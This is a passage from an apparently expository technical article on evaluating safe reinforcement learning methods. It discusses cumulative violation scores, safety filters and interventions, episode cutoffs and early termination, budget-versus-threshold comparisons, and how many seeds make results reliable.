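where $C(t)$ is the cost per episode after $t$ steps. A value of 0 means that the measured cost never exceeded the limit, and 0.5 means that it was on average half the limit too high.

| Method | Wins out of 24 | Safe final policies | Mean reward efficiency on the easiest level |
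|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 0.59 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | below 0.59 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 0.51 |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 79% | 0.48 |

P3O had the highest mean efficiency and the most wins, though only a third of the total. It also had the highest cumulative violation on five of the eight tasks. On two others, no method exceeded the limit. On the remaining task, Point Circle, in which a robot circles a point without leaving a permitted area, another method had the highest violation.

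The contrast was greatest on Humanoid Velocity, where a simulated humanoid should run without exceeding a speed limit. P3O's final policy was safe, with an average cost of 19.3 against a cost limit of 25 per episode, but during training its excess over that limit averaged more than 25 per episode. PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID also exceeded the cost limit during training and ended with safe policies, so a table of final costs would not show the training violations of any of the three methods.

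P3O's efficiency score may be partly due to its violations. The reward efficiency formula includes reward that an agent collects while it is over the limit, so a method can score higher by exceeding the limit early and becoming safe later. Counting only the reward from safe checkpoints would show how much of P3O's lead remains.

In contrast, PPO-Lagrangian's final policy was safe on almost every task, but it had only two wins, both on the easiest level. PPO-PID reached a similar mean efficiency and had less cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit. For training in a simulator, P3O or FOCOPS is probably the best starting point among these four. If accidents during training matter, PPO-PID is a better choice than its single win suggests.

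The count of wins is sensitive to the exact cost limit. P3O's seven unsafe results exceeded it narrowly, with average costs between 25.2 and 29.0. On the easiest version of Point Goal, FOCOPS had the highest reward of all eight methods, 37.2, but its average cost of 25.1 was over the limit, so PPO-Lagrangian won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. A strict limit is reasonable if the researcher sets it in advance, but readers also need the costs to see how close each method came to the limit.

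Cumulative violation also depends on the training budget. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and a method has a cost of 75 for the first 100 million steps and 20 afterwards. In a 500-million-step run, it exceeds the limit by 50 for a fifth of the run, an average excess of 10, so its cumulative violation is 10 / 25 = 0.4. If the run had stopped at 200 million steps, the score would have been 1.0, although the total excess cost would have been the same.

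The name "cumulative" is somewhat misleading, since the score is an average. Episodes on Humanoid Velocity last at most 2,000 steps, so 500 million steps contain at least 250,000 episodes. An average excess of 25 per episode adds up to more than 6 million units of cost. Over 10 million steps, the same score would represent a fiftieth of that total.

The formula ignores any cost below the limit, so a safe period can't cancel out a dangerous one. Safe episodes can still cancel out dangerous ones within a period, because Tomilin and colleagues record an average cost every million steps and calculate the excess from that average. If half the episodes in one reading have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 50, the reading is 25 and the formula gives no excess. Calculating the excess for each episode before averaging would include the excess from the episodes with a cost of 50.

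### Counting actions that something blocked

When a filter or human overseer can stop an unsafe action before it takes effect, three counts are useful. Actual harm is the number of unsafe events that happened, attempted harm is the number that would have happened without protection, and interventions are the number of times the filter or overseer stepped in.

Human oversight of this kind dates back at least to 2017, when Saunders and colleagues had humans override an agent's unsafe actions. According to Ray and colleagues, that work compared methods by how often the agent entered an undesired state over all of training. This count measures actual harm, which matters most while the overseer is present, but it doesn't show whether the agent has stopped trying dangerous actions.

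The safety layer in GUARD is an automatic filter. It replaces the agent's proposed action with the closest one that it predicts to be safe:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a} \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert a - a_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat c(s, a) \le d$$

Here $\hat c(s,a)$ is the predicted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $d$ is the limit on that cost for a single step. If the proposed action satisfies the limit, the layer does not change it. A linear model predicts the cost. Zhao and colleagues found this model effective for a drone and a robot arm with three joints, but it was less accurate for the four-legged Ant robot, whose movements are more complicated, and costs rose considerably.

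The number of interventions is a poor measure of how many harmful actions a method attempted, because a filter can miss a dangerous action or block a harmless one. Suppose the researcher in the invented example gives A a filter that stops 90% of unsafe events, gives B no filter, and trains both methods for 1,000 episodes. The filter also blocks one harmless action every two episodes, and A's behaviour is otherwise unchanged.

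| Over 1,000 episodes | Method A, with the filter | Method B, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted harm | 200 | 100 |
| Actual harm | 20 | 100 |
| Interventions | 680 | 0 |

A has one-fifth as much actual harm as B but twice as much attempted harm. Of A's 680 interventions, 180 prevented an unsafe event and 500 were false alarms. If a person had to make each one, the interventions would also take substantial time, which belongs in the training budget.

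Actual harm measures how dangerous it was to train A with its filter, while attempted harm indicates what would happen if someone deployed A's policy without it. In that case, A would return to 0.2 violations per episode. A researcher should therefore test the finished policy both with and without the filter, using a simulator for the unfiltered test if violations could cause real harm. Giving B the same filter would also make the comparison fairer, and would reduce B's actual harm to 10.

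Attempted harm is difficult to measure because nobody sees the result of a blocked action. In a simulator, the researcher can copy the state, run the blocked action in the copy and record any harm. With a real robot, the count depends on a prediction or on the overseer's judgement, and a cautious overseer will report more attempts than a relaxed one.

Counting every attempted violation can also overstate how many accidents the filter prevented. A robot that pushes against a protected boundary for 50 steps makes 50 attempts, but without the filter it might have crossed the boundary once and ended the episode. Counting unbroken series of attempts as well as single steps gives a better idea of how many accidents were prevented.

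Some environments block unsafe moves themselves. In one version of Circle2D, Eckel and colleagues' test environment, the software undoes any move into the forbidden zone but still records a cost of 1. In the next version, the agent can enter the zone, and each step inside costs 1. The same total cost therefore counts attempted violations in the first version and actual violations in the second.

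## What happens when a time limit or a safety violation ends an episode?

A researcher can end an episode when the agent takes an unsafe action, instead of blocking the action. Time limits also end episodes. Both rules affect how much practice an agent gets from its training budget and how many accidents it can have. The agent can also learn the wrong behaviour if the learning program handles the ending badly.

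### True endings and cutoffs

Some episodes end because of an event in the task, such as the agent reaching the goal or a robot falling over, and the agent can earn no reward after that. A cutoff ends an episode that could have continued. *Handling Time Limits*, part of the Farama Foundation's documentation for Gymnasium, calls the first kind of ending a termination and the second a truncation.

The distinction matters because many methods learn from their own predictions. The value of a state, $v(s)$, is the discounted return the agent expects from that state onwards. When an action brings a reward $r$ and leads to a new state $s'$, the agent moves its value estimate for the old state towards a target $y$:

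$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a true ending} \\ r + \gamma\, v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a cutoff} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright, and could stay upright forever. With a discount per step of $\gamma = 0.99$, the correct value is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the target at a cutoff should be 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. A program that treats the cutoff as a true ending uses a target of 1 instead, as if the robot had fallen.

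The robot can't see the clock, so the same state sometimes gets the right target and sometimes the wrong one, and the estimate settles in between. With a cutoff of 200 steps, one update in 200 is wrong, and the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.99 \times \frac{199}{200}} \approx 67$$

With a cutoff of 1,000 steps, it is about 91.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) showed how this error changes behaviour. In a small grid, one goal was worth 50 points and another 20, each move subtracted 1 point, and episodes stopped after three steps. An agent that treated the cutoff as a true ending always headed for the nearest goal. With the correct target, the agent headed for the more valuable goal, which is the best policy when there is no real time limit.

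Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, for example when a robot has to travel as far as possible in 300 steps. Running out of time is then a true ending, and the agent's input needs to include the time left. When Pardo and colleagues added this input for an agent controlling Hopper, the one-legged robot, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gains some distance but would be a bad policy for a robot that has to keep going.

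Mistakes in handling cutoffs have been common. Older versions of Gym used a single "done" signal for both terminations and cutoffs, while newer versions return separate signals. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* describes a July 2022 check of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial", which found that only one handled the difference correctly.

Such a mistake can easily look like a difference between methods. An earlier experiment had found that agents learned much more slowly when they stored more past experience. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result, but once they corrected the target at cutoffs, the amount of stored experience made almost no difference. The error can also grow during training, because a better agent falls less often and reaches the time limit more often. On several robot tasks, standard PPO initially kept up with a version that received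 the remaining time as an input, but later levelled off, so a comparison with a short budget could miss the difference.

### Short cutoffs on Mountain Car

The length of the cutoff matters even when the updates are correct. In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the agent loses 1 point per step. A good policy gets out in roughly 80 to 120 steps. The original versions had no cutoff, and agents typically spent a few thousand steps on their first episode. Gym later introduced a 200-step cutoff.

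Patterson and colleagues trained the same neural-network method, EQRC, with episode cutoffs of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. Shorter cutoffs gave better average results and much less variation between runs.

Part of the improvement comes from how the cutoff limits bad scores. Suppose nine agents leave the valley in 150 steps and a tenth never does:

| Cutoff | 200 | 500 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of the stuck agent | −200 | −500 | −10,000 |
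| Average return of all ten | −155 | −185 | −1,135 |

With the shortest cutoff, a complete failure looks only slightly worse than a success.

A cutoff also makes the task easier. Patterson and colleagues compare it to picking up a robot stuck in a corner and putting it back where it can learn. In a run of 100,000 steps, an agent that always gets stuck receives this help 500 times with a cutoff of 200 steps, but ten times with a cutoff of 10,000. Methods that often get stuck benefit most, so a short cutoff can hide an important difference between methods.

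Patterson and colleagues recommend a large cutoff that is still smaller than the total number of training steps. An agent that gets stuck through bad luck can then try again, but only after losing many steps. Researchers who prefer short training episodes can still test the policies over longer ones. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper and a two-legged robot in episodes of 300 steps, then tested them in episodes of up to 1 million. PPO with the correct target at cutoffs did much better than standard PPO.

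### Ending an episode at a violation

A safety rule can end an episode at the first unsafe event or when the episode's total cost passes a limit. The first option is stricter and suits tasks where even one accident is unacceptable, such as crossing a room with lava in it.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, turn this idea into a general way to train safe agents. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task.) It works as follows:

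1. The environment adds up the cost of the episode so far, $b_t = c_1 + \dots + c_t$.
2. While $b_t$ is no higher than the limit $d$, the episode continues as usual.
3. Once $b_t$ exceeds $d$, the agent enters a final state and receives a termination reward $r_e$, which the researcher sets.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning method maximises the return in this modified task, without a separate safety constraint.

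They prove that, in a task without randomness, the best policy for the modified task is also the best safe policy for the original one, provided $r_e$ is low enough. A safe policy never triggers the early ending, so its return is the same in both tasks. An unsafe policy keeps the reward it earned before the violation and then receives $r_e$. Suppose the best safe policy earns 60 points and an unsafe one earns 90 before the violation. The unsafe policy is still better when $r_e = 0$ and becomes worse only when $r_e$ is below −30.

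When costs vary by chance, ending every episode that exceeds a cost limit is stricter than applying the same limit to expected cost, because a policy whose average cost is within the limit can still exceed it in some episodes.

Early termination can save a lot of training, because the agent doesn't have to learn what to do after an accident. Sun and colleagues trained three simulated walking robots with two methods. With both methods, the robots learned to walk only if falls ended the episode.

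The disadvantage of ending an episode at a safety violation is that an agent that keeps violating the constraint sees little of the environment. Sun and colleagues therefore extended TD3, an off-policy method, with a network that summarises the agent's recent experience to help it cope with unfamiliar states. In a maze with lava, the extended method succeeded 10 times out of 10 on the easy version and 8 out of 10 on the hard one, while plain TD3 succeeded 2 times out of 10 on each.

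Early termination can also make the reported cost misleading. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested early-terminated versions of PPO and TRPO in *OmniSafe*, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, with a cost limit of 25. They explain that some of the reported costs are exactly 25.00 because the episode stops there. If no episode can cost more than 25, an average of exactly 25.00 means that the software stopped every test episode at the limit, even though the agent appears to have just met the safety requirement.

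A method whose episodes are stopped early may have a much higher cost per step than another method with the same cost per episode. An agent stopped after 200 steps with a cost of 25 has five times the cost rate of one that finishes a full 1,000-step episode with the same cost. At that rate, the first agent would reach a cost of 125 over a full episode. As with a safety filter, the researcher should therefore also test the policy without the stop.

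### Equal episodes or equal steps

Early endings also make the choice between an episode budget and a step budget more important. Suppose episodes can last up to 1,000 steps but end at the first violation. One method always has a violation, after 200 steps on average, while another always reaches the 1,000-step limit.

| | Method that ends early | Method that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 1,000 episodes: steps | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
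| Budget of 1,000 episodes: violations | 1,000 | 0 |
| Budget of 1 million steps: episodes | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Budget of 1 million steps: violations | 5,000 | 0 |

If both methods train for 1,000 episodes, the one whose episodes end early gets only a fifth as much experience as the other, so it may seem to learn slowly just because it has practiced less. Training both for 1 million steps equalizes their experience, but the method whose episodes end early then starts five times as many episodes and has five times as many violations as it did under the episode budget.

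A step budget is usually better for measuring sample efficiency, but it doesn't make all the conditions equal. A method whose episodes end early gets more starts from the same number of steps. These extra starts may help an agent that needs practice with the beginning of the task, but they may be of little use if the difficult part comes later. The imbalance also changes during training, because the method needs fewer resets as it learns to survive longer.

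The difference is small when most episodes run to the end. In the invented example, suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps unless a violation ends it, on average at step 500. A's episodes last 900 steps on average and B's last 950. With 1,000 episodes each, A still has 200 violations and B has 100. With 1 million steps each, A has about 222 and B about 105.

### When an agent gains by ending early

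Ending an episode early punishes the agent only if continuing would have increased its return. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, which takes 300 steps. Ignoring discounting, its return is −300. If it crashes after ten steps and the crash ends the episode, its return is −10. The step penalty, though meant to encourage speed, therefore rewards crashing over reaching the goal.

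A low enough termination reward solves this problem in theory. Here, reaching the goal is better than crashing only if $r_e$ is below −290. However, an agent that hasn't yet found the goal may expect to lose 1,000 points in a full episode, and it will then prefer to crash unless $r_e$ is below −990. A penalty that makes the right policy optimal may therefore be too small to help the agent find it.

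Adding the same amount to every reward can also change which policy is best. Suppose a careful policy earns 0.5 points per step for 1,000 steps and a reckless one earns 2 points per step for 200 steps before a violation ends the episode. The careful policy has the higher return, 500 to 400. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the reckless policy has the higher return, 200 to −500. If both policies always ran for 1,000 steps, the subtraction would lower both returns by 1,000 and leave their order unchanged.

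Designers often add a bonus for every step a robot stays upright, but this can also reward doing nothing. One of Pardo and colleagues' Hopper agents, trained without discounting, learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. Sun and colleagues removed the bonus during training when they compared runs with and without early termination. Without termination, every agent would have received the full bonus even if it fell, so the rewards would not have been comparable.

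Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose a softer alternative. When a step has cost $c$, their method multiplies both its reward and the discount on later rewards by

$$\alpha = e^{-\lambda c}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how severe the punishment is. With $\lambda = 0.7$, a cost of 1 roughly halves the reward for that step and the weight of everything after it. The agent learns as though the episode might have ended, but the simulation can continue. A violation therefore doesn't have to shorten the episode or cause a reset.

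Milosevic and colleagues show that, even in a tiny task, policies with the same survival score can have total costs that differ without limit. A researcher who caps total cost therefore still has to measure it directly.

Human interventions can create a similar problem. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study emergency stops, where a supervisor ends an attempt without showing the agent what it should have done. In one simulated task, the supervisor stopped a spacecraft that descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF, an existing method that learns only to avoid interventions, learned to stay away from the ground altogether. It would score well on a count of interventions, but it never landed. Their method, RIFT, also keeps the agent close to an earlier policy that encodes some knowledge of the task, and that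 agent learned to land.

### Resets on physical robots

A simulator can reset an episode almost instantly, but a person may have to pick up a fallen robot, check it for damage and carry it back to the start. Suppose a robot takes 20 steps per second and each reset takes one minute. A million steps then take about 14 hours of movement. Resets bring the total to about 31 hours if those steps are spread over 1,000 episodes, and to about 97 hours if they are spread over 5,000. One method could therefore take about three times as long as another with the same step budget, not counting repairs.

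This weakens the case for early termination as a way to save experience. If falls end the episode, the robot wastes fewer steps on the floor, but someone has to reset it more often. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a reset takes compared with the steps saved.

Someone has to watch the robot even when nothing goes wrong. Pronovost and colleagues note that human intervention data is usually expensive to collect, so they use an off-policy method that can reuse data from earlier interventions. Their algorithm alternates between collecting attempts and updating the policy, and they suggest that each round of collection could last a fixed number of attempts. Since an emergency stop ends the attempt, the supervisor can intervene at most once per attempt, so a round can't have more stops than attempts. If each round lasted a fixed number of steps instead, an agent that kept triggering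 the emergency stop would need more attempts, and so more resets, to collect the same amount of data.

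## Should a comparison fix the budget, the threshold or the harm allowed?

A fair comparison of two methods has to hold something equal, usually the budget or the threshold. A researcher who cares most about accidents could instead allow every run the same number of violations and compare what each method learns before reaching that limit. All three choices are defensible, and in the invented example they can favor different methods.

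### Thresholds and the meaning of "three times faster"

Hansen and colleagues say fixed thresholds are better than fixed budgets for judging performance. In their view, a measure should ideally lie on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so that dividing one value by another makes sense. Episode counts lie on such a scale, since 900 episodes are three times as many as 300 on any task, but scores usually don't. On Lunar Lander, for example, returns can be negative, and dividing 200 by −100 doesn't show how much better the first score is.

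Time to threshold also stays the same when a researcher reports scores on a different scale. If a paper squares every score, a threshold of 80 becomes 6,400, and every run crosses it at the same episode as before. At a fixed budget, however, squaring the scores can change which method has the higher average. A method that scores 50 on both its seeds beats one that scores 10 and 85 (an average of 50 against 47.5), but loses once the scores are squared (2,500 against about 3,660).

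A fixed budget can also be too large. If both methods solve the task long before the budget runs out, their final scores are the same and don't show which method learned faster. This almost happened with the quantum and classical agents after 250 episodes. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend setting a final target and measuring when each run reaches it.

*Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020), a guide to good practice in testing optimisers, agrees that "ten times faster" is easier to grasp than a solution that is 0.2% better, but points out that anyone who uses thresholds has to decide how to treat runs that never succeed. This seriously weakens the claim that times have a clear meaning. On its successful runs, A is 2.8 times as fast as B (700 / 250). Counting failed runs at the cap reduces the ratio to 1.3, and with the PAR10 penalty B is almost six times as fast as A. All three are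 proper ratios, but a reader who sees only "times faster" can't tell which rule produced the number.

Fixing the threshold is easiest to justify when nearly every run reaches it and reaching it has a practical meaning, such as that a robot can climb a flight of stairs.

### What a fixed budget guarantees

With a fixed budget, the researcher knows in advance how much training the comparison will take. Two methods with five seeds each and 1,000 episodes per run will take 10,000 episodes, whatever the agents learn. Every completed run also has a score, even if the agent learned nothing, so the researcher needs no special rule for failures.

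Patterson and colleagues fix the number of steps when every sample matters, because the result then shows how good the policy is after that much experience. This is what an engineer who can borrow a robot for a week wants to know. *Benchmarking in Optimization* recommends reporting both trials and computing time, since either may be scarce.

The main weakness of fixing the budget is that the result holds only for that budget. According to the same guide, optimisers that build a model of the problem tend to do best with small budgets, while evolution strategies, which repeatedly mutate and select solutions, become more competitive with medium and large ones. Reinforcement learning has similar reversals between model-based and model-free methods.

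Hansen and colleagues also object that a difference in score is hard to interpret. This is a good objection when the score is a return made up of bonuses and penalties that a designer invented. It is much weaker when the score is the share of parcels a robot delivers, because a robot that delivers 90% has one third fewer failed deliveries than one that delivers 85%.

### Scoring the whole curve

A researcher can avoid choosing a single point on the learning curve by averaging performance over the whole curve. Patterson and colleagues call this average the return rate, and consider it natural when it matters how much reward an agent collects while learning. For example, a program that learns to set prices while serving real customers loses money through its early mistakes, even if its final policy is excellent.

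The average still depends on where the curve ends. Suppose that each successful run in the invented example scores 0 until it reaches the threshold and then jumps to its final level, which is 85 for A and 90 for B. With the average times of 250 and 700 episodes, the totals after $N$ episodes, for $N$ of at least 700, are

$$\text{A: } 85\,(N - 250), \qquad \text{B: } 90\,(N - 700)$$

After 1,000 episodes, A's average is 63.75 and B's is 27. B has had the better policy since episode 700, but its total doesn't catch up with A's until episode 8,350. A researcher who stops at 5,000 episodes would rank A first by average over the whole curve and B first by final performance.

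A normalised average can also depend on which methods are compared. Tomilin and colleagues scale reward efficiency by the best final reward in the comparison, so adding a method with a higher final reward on one task lowers every other method's score on that task. The other methods keep their ranking on that task, but their ranking by average score over several tasks may change.

### Allowing the same number of accidents

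Fixing the harm means setting a budget counted in violations instead of episodes. On a plot with violations along the horizontal axis, a vertical line shows what each method achieved before a given number of violations, and a horizontal line shows how many violations each method took to reach a threshold. Daneshmand and colleagues measured the second quantity when they counted their robots' falls.

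In the invented example, A has 0.2 violations per episode and B has 0.1, so B always gets twice as many episodes from the same allowance:

| Violations allowed per run | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes for A / B | 250 / 500 | 300 / 600 | 350 / 700 | 400 / 800 | 500 / 1,000 |
| Successful runs of A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Successful runs of B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

B becomes as likely as A to produce a trained agent when each run is allowed 70 violations. When both methods get the same number of episodes, B catches up at 700 episodes, by which time an A run that keeps training has had 140 violations. Fixing the harm allowed therefore helps B, but someone who can accept only 60 violations is still more likely to get a trained agent from A, despite its higher violation rate, because A needs so few episodes when it works.

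This comparison suits a team whose robot can survive perhaps 20 falls before it needs expensive repairs. The experiment also needs a limit on steps, because an agent that stands still may never use up its allowance. The count treats a scratch and a broken leg as equal unless the researcher weights them differently. When the allowance is very small, luck largely determines how long a run lasts. With an allowance of one violation and a 20% chance of a violation in each episode, a run of A would last five episodes on average, but about one run in five would end in the first episode and about one in nine would last more than ten.

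CRAX does the reverse and measures harm at a fixed budget, which suits someone who has already decided how long to train.

### What theorists hold fixed

Theorists have no single definition of efficiency either. Let $J^*$ be the expected return of the best policy and $J(\pi)$ that of policy $\pi$. To define sample complexity, a theorist chooses an accuracy $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and asks how many episodes a method needs before the policy $\hat\pi$ it returns satisfies

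$$\Pr\left(J(\hat\pi) \ge J^* - \epsilon\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

This is a threshold of $J^* - \epsilon$ combined with a required success rate. The matching experiment measures how many episodes it takes for, say, 80% of runs to reach the threshold. That number is 750 for B and unknown for A. Another version of sample complexity counts every episode in which the current policy is more than $\epsilon$ below the best, including relapses after a first success.

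Regret, the missed return in Korkmaz's theorem, is a sum over a fixed number of episodes:

$$\text{regret}(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(J^* - J(\pi_n)\right) = N J^* - \sum_{n=1}^{N} J(\pi_n)$$

Since $N J^*$ is the same for every method, the method with the lowest regret also has the largest area under its curve of expected returns. If 90 is the best possible score in the invented example, A and B have equal regret after 8,350 episodes, the same point at which their totals were equal. An experiment on regret must score the policy the agent uses during training, including its exploration, because testing the policy without exploration would leave out part of the loss.

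In best-policy identification, a method must pick a good policy at the end of training, and the reward it collects along the way doesn't count. The problem comes from bandits, simple tasks in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with random rewards. In the fixed-confidence form, the method stops once it has enough evidence, and theorists count the samples it used. In the fixed-budget form, it gets a set number of samples, and theorists measure how often it picks the wrong policy.

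| Convention | Fixed in advance | Measured | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample complexity | Accuracy and failure probability | Episodes needed | Time by which a set share of runs reach a threshold |
| Regret | Number of episodes | Total missed return | Area under the learning curve |
| Identification, fixed confidence | Failure probability | Episodes until the method stops itself | Time to a stop that the method chooses |
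| Identification, fixed budget | Number of episodes | Chance of naming a wrong policy | Success rate at a fixed budget |

The fixed-confidence row differs from most experiments with thresholds, in which the researcher watches the score and ends the run without the agent detecting that it has succeeded. The measured time in those experiments therefore leaves out the work of recognising success, which is necessary when nobody knows the right threshold in advance.

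A good result under one convention may not carry over to another. An agent designed for low regret avoids options that look bad, so it may be slow to confirm which policy is best. Theoretical guarantees usually cover every task in some class, including the hardest, while an experiment covers only the tasks the researcher picked.

Theorists who study search heuristics, the trial-and-error optimisers that COCO tests, have had the same debate. They traditionally measured only the expected time to find the best solution. *Towards a Theory-Guided Benchmarking Suite for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) credits Jansen and Zarges with suggesting that theorists also study the solution quality a method reaches within a fixed budget. *Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis* (2020) argues for measuring the time to reach intermediate targets, and notes that a proof about the time to the best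 solution often gives these results with little extra work.

### How much a few seeds can show

Whatever the researcher holds equal, the result is an estimate from a limited number of runs. A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true average. For scores that roughly follow a bell curve, the usual formula is

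$$\bar m \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\bar m$ is the average over $n$ runs, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ is a multiplier that is large for small samples. It is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten. With the same standard deviation, ten runs therefore give an interval less than a third as wide as three runs do.

Tomilin and colleagues measured how the number of seeds affects uncertainty on CRAX by training every baseline with 20 seeds on the eight easiest tasks. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Further gains were small, so they used ten seeds for their main results. With ten seeds, the interval was about ±5% on the easiest tasks but still around ±30% on the hardest.

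Even an uncertainty of 22% is large for comparing two methods. If each average is independently uncertain by 22%, the difference between them is uncertain by roughly $\sqrt 2 \times 22\% \approx 31\%$. A 15% lead on a typical task with five seeds could easily be due to chance.

A narrow interval can mislead too. On two CRAX tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. Patterson and colleagues give a similar example with DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, where about 5% of runs do extremely badly. The probability that ten runs include none of these failures is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. When that happens, the researcher overestimates the average and underestimates how much it varies. In this case, about 20 runs were enough for reliable intervals and about 30 for an accurate average.

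### Intervals and profiles over many tasks

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* brought these problems to wide attention in 2021. Its case study ran five methods on the 100,000-step Atari benchmark, with 100 runs of each method on each game. The researchers drew small random groups from these runs to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported. The medians in the original papers were far too high or too low in several cases, and DER may be better than another retuned Rainbow that had seemed to beat it. When methods were compared by their medians, detecting a true improvement of 25% took 25 runs per game, and detecting one of 10% took 100.

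The paper recommends calculating intervals with a stratified bootstrap. For each game separately, the researcher randomly draws as many runs as there were originally, with replacement. The researcher then recalculates the overall score, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Pooling the games makes this practical, because ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores. That was enough for good intervals in the paper's tests, although with three runs per game the intervals were too narrow.

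The paper also recommends plotting a score profile, which shows the share of all runs that score above each possible threshold $\tau$. For $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each,

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

where $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on task $m$, and the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. A profile uses a single budget but all thresholds at once, so it removes one of the two arbitrary choices. When two profiles cross, one method does better at low thresholds and the other at high ones.

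To summarize scores in a single number, the paper recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It varies less between experiments than the median, but it can hide failures. If 15 of 20 runs score 85 and five collapse to zero, the mean is about 64, but the interquartile mean is 85, the same as for a method that scores 85 on every run. Patterson and colleagues saw DQN agents fly off into space on Lunar Lander and, on another task, learn to jump off a cliff immediately. They consider the interquartile mean most useful for combining many tasks, some trivial and some nearly impossible, and warn against using it to discard bad runs on one task. Discarding those runs would be especially unwise in a safety comparison.

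### Adding seeds until the answer is clear

The number of seeds can also be a stopping criterion for the whole experiment. Training more seeds whenever a result looks uncertain makes a false alarm more likely, because each extra test is another chance to find a difference by luck. If two methods are equally good and are compared five times at the usual 5% level as seeds are added, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

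Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, correct for this. Their procedure for two methods works as follows:

1. The researcher trains a small batch of seeds, for example five per method, and calculates the difference between the methods' total scores.
2. A program shuffles the scores between the two methods in many different ways, and calculates the difference each time.
3. If the real difference is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the experiment ends and the higher-scoring method is probably better.
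4. Otherwise the researcher trains another batch, up to a maximum number of batches set in advance.

Dividing the allowed error of 5% among the batches makes the early tests strict. With five batches of five seeds, the experiment ends after the first batch only if every run of one method beats every run of the other. In the invented example it would continue, because A has both the fastest and slowest runs.

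Mathieu and colleagues' AdaStop software detected the difference between SAC and TD3 on a simulated running robot in 82% of trials, using an average of 12 seeds per method. Standard tests with a fixed number of seeds needed 15 for a similar detection rate. In another comparison, five seeds were enough to separate SAC from PPO on the same robot, but 30 were not enough on Hopper. AdaStop reports the two methods as equal in such cases, which means only that the test found no difference within its budget.

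The saving of three seeds is useful but modest, and the procedure covers only one task at a time. With very small batches, it can detect almost nothing. Its strict guarantee applies to testing whether two methods have the same distribution of scores, but researchers usually want to compare averages. In simulations with equal averages, the false alarm rate rose to nearly 10% when one method's scores were split evenly between two levels, and to 20% when one method was slightly worse most of the time but occasionally did very well. Methods that sometimes collapse may have similarly uneven scores.

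### Can researchers afford a reliable ranking?

Ranking many methods over many tasks takes far more runs than comparing two on one task. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) attempted a thorough ranking in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, to find which methods work well on a wide range of tasks with little or no tuning. They required every method to be complete, meaning that it comes with its own rule for choosing hyperparameters. In their experiments, this rule usually drew the settings at random from a fixed range. A method that works only after careful tuning then gets a low average, as it should when the aim is to find methods that need little tuning.

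To put tasks on a common scale, they replaced each score with the share of a reference method's runs that it equals or beats. A score at least as good as 70% of those runs becomes 0.7. They then weighted the tasks and reference methods using an imaginary game. One player picks a method, and an opponent picks the task and reference method that give that method the lowest score. This prevents a method from ranking first just because the benchmark contains many tasks that suit it.

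They ran 11 methods 10,000 times each on 15 simple tasks, for a total of 1.65 million runs. Even so, their most cautious intervals separated only the top two methods from the other nine, whose order remained uncertain. PPO had the lowest score, 0.05, compared with 0.46 for the top method. This doesn't show that a well-tuned PPO performs poorly, because they chose the settings at random and, on tasks with continuous states, used linear models instead of neural networks.

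Four years later, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position* that rigorous rankings often require too much computation to be practical. They collected about 334,000 runs for every combination of eight methods and 14 tasks, treated the results as the truth, and simulated 1,000 smaller experiments of each size. Bootstrap intervals were generally unreliable with fewer than 100 seeds per method and task, and many influential papers used between one and five. With the game-based weights, finding the best method could take 1,000 seeds or more unless one method was better on every task.

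They advise making weaker claims about rankings and doing more scientific testing, meaning controlled experiments on how a method works. In one such experiment, agents explored a small maze with four rooms. Starting episodes in rarely visited places improved the policy throughout the maze, which the return from the usual starting point would not have shown. Experiments like this teach researchers more per run, but they can still require a lot of computation. They ran each method 100 times, which was feasible because the maze was tiny. Scientific testing also doesn't help an engineer who has to choose a method on a short deadline.

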